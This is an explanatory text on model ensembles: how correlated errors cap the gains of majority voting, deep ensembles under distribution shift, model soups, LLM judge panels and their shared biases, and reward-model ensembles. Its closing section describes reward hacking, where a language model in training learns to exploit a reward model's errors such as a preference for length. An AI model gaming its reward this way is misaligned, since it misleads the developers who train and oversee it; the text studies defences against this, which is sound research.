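Models trained differently can still find the same cases hard, which limits how much voting reduces error. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 5% for every member, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 80%. Each member is then wrong on 20% of all cases. Even if the members' errors are independent within each group of cases, they are correlated overall because most of them fall on the hard cases. A majority vote of three members is wrong 18.5% of the time. With a very large number of members, the vote is almost always right on easy cases and almost always wrong on hard ones, so its error rate is again about 20%, the same as a single member's.

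Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, analysed a version of this problem in which difficulty varies continuously. They considered true-or-false questions and gave each model j a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j.

U is the same for all models and is low when the question is hard, while ξ_j is specific to the model. Both are independent standard normal variables. A model with error rate ε answers wrongly when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(ε), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for accuracy on the line.

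For a question with a given U, the models' errors are independent and each has the probability

p(U) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(ε) − √ρ · U) / √(1 − ρ)).

By the same reasoning as in Condorcet's theorem, a very large ensemble is right if p(U) is below one half and wrong if it is above. The probability exceeds one half when U is less than Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ. Because U follows a standard normal distribution, this happens on a fraction

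Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

of questions, and the ensemble's error rate cannot fall below this floor. For models with 20% error each, the formula gives:

| Correlation of hidden scores | Lowest possible ensemble error |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

In this model, a majority vote is the best possible way to combine the answers, because all the members are equally accurate and neither answer is more likely than the other. If the members differed in accuracy, or if there were separate information about which questions are hard, another rule might do better.

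Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average hidden correlation of 0.55 for 12 language models answering medical questions. For two models with 20% error each, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 between their errors. Using 0.33 in the formula by mistake would give a floor of 7% instead of 13%.

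The floor also depends on the hidden-score model's assumption that p(U) approaches 1 as questions get harder, which means there are always some questions on which every member is more likely to be wrong than right. If the members had no shared misconceptions and merely guessed on hard questions, with error rates approaching but never exceeding 50%, a large enough ensemble could still get them right.

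The medical questions provide some support for the hidden-score model. Turkmen and colleagues turned 4,183 exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false ones, and fitted the hidden-score model to each language model's error rate and to how often each pair erred together. The fitted model closely reproduced how often three, four or more language models were wrong on the same question, which the researchers had not fitted directly. Evidence for the floor is weaker. The lowest average error of their ensembles was 16.3%, with five members, and larger ensembles had higher error. But the researchers attribute much of that increase to their method of combining answers, which had to learn the best response to every possible pattern of votes. Twelve members can produce 4,096 patterns, many of which appeared rarely or never in the data used for learning.

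## How neural network ensembles perform on shifted data

Averaging helps most when members make different mistakes, but a change of domain can alter how alike their mistakes are. If every member recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, they will all fail together on a waterbird in a field. If the training data left them free to learn different things, as with the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained, they may disagree more on new data, and averaging may then help more. Researchers have studied this mainly with deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. A developer builds and uses one as follows:

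1. Choose one network design and one training procedure.
2. Train several copies, typically five to ten, on the full training set. Each copy starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different order.
3. Give each new input to every copy, and average the probabilities that the copies assign to each class.
4. Answer with the class that has the highest average, and use that average as the confidence.

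Suppose an ensemble of three networks classifies an unusual photo as a dog or a cat, and its members give "dog" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 10%. The ensemble averages these and predicts "dog" with 65% confidence, although each member had at least 90% confidence in its own prediction. But if all three members give "dog" a probability of 95% and the photo shows a cat, the ensemble is wrong with 95% confidence.

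### Confidence under growing shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with other ways of estimating confidence. The simplest uses the probabilities of one ordinary network. Temperature scaling divides that network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on validation data. Dropout runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results. Stochastic variational inference learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value.

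The researchers made the test data less and less like the training data. They rotated and moved handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to photos from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics, and records of online advertisements with some entries randomly replaced.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. The table gives this error in percentage points across all the corrupted versions of each photo collection. The upper quartile is the value that the error met or exceeded in a quarter of those versions.

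| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles were the most accurate method on corrupted photos and did best on most measures across the datasets, but every method's accuracy and calibration worsened as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, which uses a single number to correct a network's confidence, worked well on familiar photos and mild corruptions, but a number that works for familiar data may be wrong for other data. On the altered advertising records, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

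Two other methods beat the ensembles in some tests. Variational inference did best on heavily altered digits, though it was hard to train on larger problems. Dropout gave better probabilities than the ensembles on the advertising data when the researchers replaced more than 60% of the categorical entries.

Even the best method was far from trustworthy in a test on DNA. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

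Training and running ten networks takes about ten times as much compute as one. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks provided most of the benefit, although adding more, up to 50, continued to improve results.

### Would one larger network do as well?

A developer could spend the same money on a bigger network instead of an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shifts, so the researchers concluded that size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

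Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing models with equal in-distribution (ID) performance. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks trained by Miller and colleagues and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier work. They also trained five copies each of ten network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, and built ensembles from four copies at a time. They tested all the models on newly collected photos, photos from another source and artificially corrupted photos.

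For the single networks, in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy along a line, as Miller and colleagues had found. The ensembles were more accurate than their members on new photos, but they fell on the same line, so they had no effective robustness. Two scores for the quality of predicted probabilities and a measure of calibration showed the same pattern. Ensembles that mixed different designs had no effective robustness either.

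The two studies are compatible if the networks that Ovadia and colleagues widened had lower in-distribution accuracy than the ensembles. Doubling a network's width is only one way to enlarge it, and it may not help as much as ensembling the network with nine others.

Abe and colleagues also compared predictions photo by photo. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly the same average error as one larger network, a WideResNet, on both familiar and newly collected photos. The ensemble and the WideResNet also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same photos. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar photos and 0.76 on new ones, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of equal quality.

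A common explanation for the ensembles' better confidence estimates is that members disagree more on unfamiliar data. To test it, Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction by

U = 1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the probability of class c. U is 0 when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance between the members.

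In the dog example, the ensemble's uncertainty of 0.455 consists of 0.152 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.303 from their disagreement. Both increased on new photos. But among photos on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and new photos, so it added little information about whether a photo came from a new source.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. Their results may not apply to ensembles of simpler models, such as random forests. Their main evidence also comes from photo collections where accuracy on in-distribution data predicts accuracy on out-of-distribution data well. At the fifth Dutch hospital, accuracy varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed. An ensemble might help there because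 its result would depend less on any single seed.

### Later evidence

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested methods for estimating uncertainty on six *WILDS* datasets, which contain real shifts. Ensembling generally improved performance and calibration by a significant margin, except for fine-tuned transformer language models. These gains are relative to the ensembles' own members, so they do not show that a larger network would have done worse. The researchers set the tumour slides aside because they traced much of the accuracy lost there to batch normalisation, a component that rescales signals inside the network. If they are right, changing that component might recover much of the loss without an ensemble.

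The objection has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies random-feature models, simplified networks in which training changes only the last layer. It proves that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, provided each member has more than enough parameters to fit the training data.

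Experiments suggest that when training data are scarce, an ensemble of language models can outperform a single model of any size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. They measured loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. Extrapolating from four model sizes, they estimated that a single model's loss would never fall below 3.43, however large the model. For an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. Tuning the members for use in an ensemble, which meant letting each one overfit more, lowered the limit to 3.27. This is 0.16 below the single-model limit, which means that the ensemble would give the correct token a probability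 about 17% higher, as a geometric average.

Kim and colleagues then trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and also beat the estimated limit for ordinary single models. One network can therefore provide most of an ensemble's benefit, as Abe and colleagues would expect, but the ensemble still has to be trained first. Kim and colleagues measured loss on text from the same source as the training data, so their results do not directly show how these models perform on shifted data.

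*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that larger models overfit limited data sooner, while adding ensemble members usually reduces overfitting. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives conditions under which an ensemble with enough members beats every individual model in a certain range of sizes, even if those models stop training at their best points.

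Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) make the most direct comparison between ensembles and single models with equal resources in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They compared pairs and triples of language models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or used the same training compute. Most of the ensembles still had a higher loss than the single model, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew, because disagreement between members, and with it the benefit of averaging, shrinks more slowly with size than the rest of the avoidable loss. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually have a lower loss than single models.

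On specialised data such as chess games, music notation and chemical formulas, ensemble members could disagree several times as much, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the ensemble already beat the larger model in some cases. This suggests that ensembles may help more on unfamiliar data than ordinary tests indicate. The finding also qualifies the conclusion of Abe and colleagues, who studied much smaller networks and matched them by in-distribution performance rather than compute.

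### Members with the same pretraining

Few developers can afford to pretrain several large models. Fine-tuning one downloaded model several times is much cheaper, but the resulting ensemble members tend to be alike. Training can be pictured as moving through a landscape where each position is a setting of the network's parameters and the height is the loss. Networks with different random starts often end in different valleys, but according to *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025), models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to settle in the same one. Their errors are then highly correlated, so by the variance formula, adding more of them helps little.

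Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how quickly shared training removes the benefit. They trained small language models together for part of a run, then split them into branches that saw the remaining data in different orders. They compared how much averaging lowered the loss for these branches and for models trained separately from the start. If b is the length of the shared training and T the length of the whole run, the share of the benefit lost was approximately

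0.857 · (b/T)^0.445.

Models that share the first half of training lose about 63% of the benefit. Those that share the first 90% lose about 82%, although this figure is an extrapolation beyond the branches that the researchers trained.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added parameters, made the members even more alike. They disagreed two to four times less than branches fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with all parameters trainable. Rewarding members for disagreeing made each one worse, which largely cancelled the extra gain.

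Ensembling can still help when the networks share pretraining. Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles on six tasks. Five of these used pretrained networks, and ensembling helped on most of them.

### Averaging parameters

Fine-tuned models' similarity makes another method possible. Instead of averaging their predictions, a developer can average their parameters, which produces what Wortsman and colleagues called a model soup in 2022. If θ_k are the parameters of model k and f(x; θ) is the prediction of a network with parameters θ, the two methods are

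ensemble: (1/K) · Σ f(x; θ_k)

soup: f(x; (1/K) · Σ θ_k).

The ensemble runs K networks for every input, whereas the soup runs one. Zhou and colleagues explain that soups work because the fine-tuned models lie in the same valley, where the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. In a bowl, the loss midway between two points is no higher than the average of their losses, and is often lower.

Averaging the parameters of two networks trained from different random starts may produce a network with higher loss than either. For example, one network might use its first internal unit to detect stripes and its second to detect spots, while the other does the reverse. Averaging their parameters could produce two units that each respond to a mixture of stripes and spots, so the new network can no longer distinguish them.

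Soups of fine-tuned models are often about as accurate as ensembles of the same models, but they gain less than ensembles of networks trained from scratch. A soup also gives only one prediction for each input, so a user can't see whether the original models disagreed. If a three-member ensemble gives an average of 65% for "dog", the separate predictions show whether all three members gave 65% or whether they gave 95%, 90% and 10%.

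Studies differ on how much can be learned from disagreement among an ensemble's members. Abe and colleagues found that it added little to what the members' own uncertainty already showed. But among the larger language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, disagreement was better than a single model's uncertainty at indicating where that model's predictions differed most from those of a stronger model.

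### Pairing a large model with a small one

A cheaper way to keep a second opinion is to add a much smaller model. In an Asymmetric Duo, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune a large and a small network separately, each from its own pretrained model, and add their raw scores for each class:

f_duo(x) = a · f_large(x) + b · f_small(x).

They choose a and b to maximize the probability of the correct answers in the validation data, which takes seconds. If the small model is useless, b can fall to zero.

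Suppose the large model's raw scores are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", which correspond to 73% confidence in "cat". The small model's scores are 0 and 3. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the combined scores are 1.6 and 1.4. The answer is still "cat", but the confidence falls to 55%.

The researchers paired four large networks with many small ones and tested them on photos of everyday objects and wildlife, including newly collected photos and photos from unfamiliar camera traps. In one possible pair, the large network has 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while the small one has 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy and adds about 11% to the computation. Pairs were consistently more accurate than the large network alone when the small network added at least 10% to the computation. Networks smaller than that sometimes reduced accuracy slightly, and giving both networks equal weight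 often made unbalanced pairs much worse.

The benefit for confidence was more reliable. The pair was almost always better than the large model at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. This held even when the researchers kept the large model's answers and used the pair only to estimate confidence. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person could therefore handle more photos itself while still getting 98% of them right. Calibration hardly changed, because the researchers had already applied temperature scaling to the large models.

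All the tests used image classification. The developer also chooses a and b using familiar data, so they may no longer suit the two models if a shift affects one model more than the other.

### Choosing weights for a change in the classes

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) addresses this problem for label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. Suppose a rare class makes up 10% of cases. One weighting of the ensemble's members gives error rates of 10% on the common class and 70% on the rare one, and another gives 20% and 40%. The first has the lower overall error, 16% against 22%. But if the rare class grows to half of all cases, the first weighting's overall error rises to 40% and the second's to 30%.

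Their method would choose the second weighting if the developer accepted an error of up to, say, 25% on the original mix of classes. Let q₀ be that mix, q any other mix, and R(w, q) the ensemble's expected error under q when its members have weights w. The developer sets an acceptable error τ. The fragility of w is the smallest κ for which

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q₀) for every mix q.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same and increases as they move apart. A low κ means that the error rises slowly as the mix of classes changes. To minimise κ, the method computes the error on each class, finds the mix that raises the error most relative to its distance from q₀, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that mix, and repeats. It measures error as the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so each adjustment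 is quick to compute and takes no longer with more data.

Cetinkaya and colleagues combined eight openly available language models. Two of their tests were rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5) and sorting questions into six types (TREC). In the most extreme version of each test, every example belonged to the class that the models found hardest. Accuracy was as follows:

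| Way of combining the models | SST-5 | TREC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal weights | 25.1% | 61.7% |
| Majority vote | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| Weights with the lowest average error | 28.3% | 67.1% |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 69.9% |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 36.3% | 72.0% |

A test in which every example belongs to one class favours a method designed for label shift, because a system gains simply by choosing that class more often. A system that always chose it would score 100%. The average over all degrees of shift is more informative. On that measure, the method scored 74.1% on TREC, against 71.3% for the best single model. The gain on SST-5 was smaller, with 40.3% against 39.9%.

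The method's advantage was also small on natural shifts. When the researchers set the ensemble weights on news headlines from 2012–2015 and tested on headlines from 2016–2018, accuracy was 78.8%, against 78.4% for the next-best methods. On the toxic comments from *WILDS*, worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, two percentage points above the next-best method. Overall accuracy on these comments was 72.1%, far below the 92.2% that Koh and colleagues reported for a classifier trained on the task, so better weights did not make up for the weaker models in the ensemble.

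The developer also has to choose τ without knowing how large the shift will be. On SST-5, raising τ improved accuracy under severe shift, up to a point, but lowered it when the classes did not change.

Cetinkaya and colleagues call their artificial label shifts adversarial, but they changed only the class proportions and did not design inputs to fool the models. Combining weak defences has not reliably protected models against deliberate attack.

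## Ensembles of language models and their shared errors

Averaging probabilities requires access to a model's internal calculations, but anyone can collect answers from language models and count them. Developers may ask one model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, let several models vote, or have a panel of models grade another model's work. Asking one model repeatedly can remove only errors that vary between attempts. A vote between models can also remove a mistake that one model makes every time, as long as most of the others don't make it. A panel can dilute one judge's bias, such as a preference for its own writing style, but not a bias that all the judges share.

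### Several answers from one model

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may reason differently on each attempt. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled several attempts and chose the most common answer. With 40 attempts per question, all four models in the study were more accurate at arithmetic than when they answered once, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. For PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

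Voting over repeated attempts can work even if the model is right less than half the time. With enough attempts, the most common answer is almost certain to be the one the model is most likely to give. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large vote will almost certainly be right. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the correct answer is often the most common one in reasoning tasks because several valid arguments lead to it, while faulty arguments tend to lead to different answers.

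But suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A vote of 40 attempts is then right about 22% of the time, and a vote of 400 less than 1% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy on a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. If a question has only two possible answers, all wrong answers are the same, so Condorcet's jury theorem applies.

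### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model can correct the consistent mistakes of the first only if it does not share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
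|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Shared developers explain only part of the agreement. According to a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. A shared company adds 2 percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. The effects are closer in size on the Hugging Face data, where a shared company adds about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8 and the same increase in accuracy about 5.

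The comparison with random choices makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, so two strangers would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. Mistakes in the answer key could also increase agreement, because accurate models would all choose the correct answer and the researchers would count this as a shared error. Such cases would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models, which make fewer real ones.

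In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate up to 20 firms that each picked a model at random, ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, so the figure doesn't measure errors alone. But it does show that even when firms use different models, a rejected applicant has fewer second chances than the number of firms suggests.

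### Two measures of similarity

Agreement on joint errors leaves out how often two models err on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, include this in a measure called CAPA, which compares the models' overall agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models assign to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ the average probabilities that they assign to the correct option. If every question has m options, then

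observed agreement A = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o),

expected agreement E = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1),

CAPA = (A − E)/(1 − E).

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 is the maximum. Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also distinguishes a model that gives one option slightly more probability than the others from a model that gives that option nearly all the probability, whereas Kim and colleagues' measure does not.

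The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each model in a group is right on 80% of four-option questions and is always certain of its answer. The models might all fail on the same questions but pick wrong options at random, or fail on independent questions but pick the same wrong option whenever they fail together:

| Pattern of errors | Same wrong option | CAPA | Error of a three-model vote |
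|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same questions, random wrong options | 33% | 0.62 | 20.0% |
| Independent questions, same wrong option | 100% | 0.08 | 10.4% |

In this example, CAPA is the better guide to whether a vote will help. In practice, both measures rise with accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent confirmations. The Helm and résumé data provide separate evidence.

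### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. The majority vote was correct on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was correct on 98.4%. The researchers conclude that the group "knows" the answers, but that no way of combining the models' answers can recover this knowledge without the answer key.

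The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time. To get a score that high from their guesses, someone would have to know whose answer to pick on each question.

In whole numbers, the vote was right on 257 questions, the best model on 276 and at least one model on 300. So on 43 questions, at least one model was right but the vote was wrong. On 22 of these, at most three models were right. The other 12 or more votes were split among three wrong options, so at least one wrong option got four or more votes and the correct answer could not win. On the remaining 21, at least four models were right, but too many of the wrong votes went to the same option. Five correct votes can win if the ten wrong ones split four, three and three, but Manrique and colleagues report that the models that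 failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some of the hardest questions show where shared errors come from. One depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and two depended on a document missing from the prompt. On others, the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", but models tended to choose a more specific option. A sixteenth model lacking the same information would probably have made the same mistake.

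Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with, although Manrique and colleagues say that it does not help. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. It lost to the four best because every model had one vote, including two that scored below 60%. Someone who picked a model without testing it would probably have done better with the vote. But a lawyer who had seen these results would have good reason to use Gemini alone, because its lead over each of the other models was statistically significant. The researchers tested only a plain majority vote, so the results do not rule out other voting rules.

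### Panels of judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. Shared errors distort the grades directly. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which changes a model's measured accuracy by

P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

The first term is larger for weak models that share the judge's mistakes, and the second is larger for models better than the judge. As expected, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

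Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded written answers without a key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Grades can therefore be biased even when no model grades its own work.

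Using several judges would solve this if their errors were independent. Kohli tested the nine-model panel from the earlier effective-number example on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. Kohli's predictions for independent judges use each judge's own error pattern, and also account for item difficulty in the three datasets where 100 people had labelled each item.

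| Dataset | Panel's vote | Best judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the score to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies would not have helped much, because errors correlated at about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In the Colombian study, too, models' answers resembled those of models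 with similar ability, rather than those of models from the same company.

Some of these errors may occur because the judges interpret the task in the same way. The correct label on MNLI was the one most of the 100 people chose, and many items were ambiguous. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", so they may have applied that label more broadly than people do. Clearer definitions might correct this.

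Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best judge, which a developer without labels can't do. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. Kohli suggests that a 2024 study led by Pat Verga reported better results for panels because it compared them with the average judge.

Smaller models show the same pattern. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how accurately models with up to 14 billion parameters check answers against a reference solution. The five best judges can form ten juries of three, whose accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points is half the standard error reported for scores near 89%, and that jury is the best of the ten compared.

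Laddha and colleagues also let three judges read one another's verdicts and revise their own over as many as five rounds. The best of these debates scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for the same model judging alone. A debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. The researchers think a confident wrong verdict can lead a judge to change one that was right at first. A plain vote avoids this problem because the judges don't see one another's verdicts.

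Judges of different kinds may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of grades, with three language models that write explanations. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Selecting confident errors is likely to pick out mislabeled items and items that mislead every judge, so the overlap may be smaller on ordinary errors.

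The overlap limits the benefit of a common way to combine judges, in which a cheap judge decides clear cases and passes doubtful ones to an expensive judge. With Jev as the cheap judge, this method beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct grades to decide which cases to pass on. The method can still save a lot of money, because the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

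### When combining helps

Voting worked well on GSM8K because the attempts were equally good on average and their wrong answers were scattered. The Colombian vote had neither advantage, since the models scored from 57.7% to 90.5% and their wrong answers clustered. It still did better than an average model, as did Kohli's panel on MNLI. A vote is therefore most useful when the candidates are about equally good or nobody knows which is best, and when most of them don't give the same wrong answer.

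A model can also improve by training on another model's answers. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used their answers to train larger ones. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the small models had 79.2% accuracy, and training on their answers raised the large models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gain was larger for tasks on which the two models had been less similar, even after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

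Part of the gain came from the large model learning to use what it already knew. To isolate the rest, the researchers looked at questions that the small model answered correctly but the large model got wrong even when trained on the true answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the large model got 42.2% of these questions right, so it had learned something it did not already know.

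Outside evidence can make even a single correct answer useful. If a program must pass a set of tests, a developer can generate many versions and keep one that passes, even if most fail. In the Colombian study, someone could look up the law each model cited. The check must use information the models lack, because another model with the same misconception would approve the wrong answer.

### Ensembles of reward models

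A reward model scores answers during the training of a language model. Developers usually train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model learns to produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. Training therefore steers the language model towards the reward model's mistakes, whereas an ordinary judge only grades the answers it is given.

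An ensemble makes this harder, because an answer that fools one reward model may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used two cautious ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_J, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes. One takes the lowest score. The other lowers the average when the members disagree:

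score = average of r_j − λ · variance of r_j,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Neither gives protection against an answer that every member overrates by the same amount, because the lowest score is then too high as well and the variance is zero.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, both during training and when a finished model generated several answers and the ensemble picked one. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as such members tend to make more similar errors. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members had similar error patterns. For example, if the people comparing answers tended to choose longer ones, every reward model trained on their choices could learn to overrate length.

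Later work has reduced the computation these ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network except for a small final layer, ensembles fine-tuned with LoRA, and model soups. It reports that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than those with separate final layers. This is plausible, because members that share everything except the last layer cannot differ much.

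Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much protection an ensemble gives when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the average score's error, and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most

√(2 · v · ln K),

apart from any constant error that affects all answers to a question equally.

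Suppose five reward models have equally large errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Averaging their scores reduces the error variance v to 0.6 of a single model's, which lowers the limit by about 23%. Averaging infinitely many models would lower it by only 29%. Searching over more answers can cancel the benefit, since the limit for five models and 320 answers is about the same as for one model and 32 answers.

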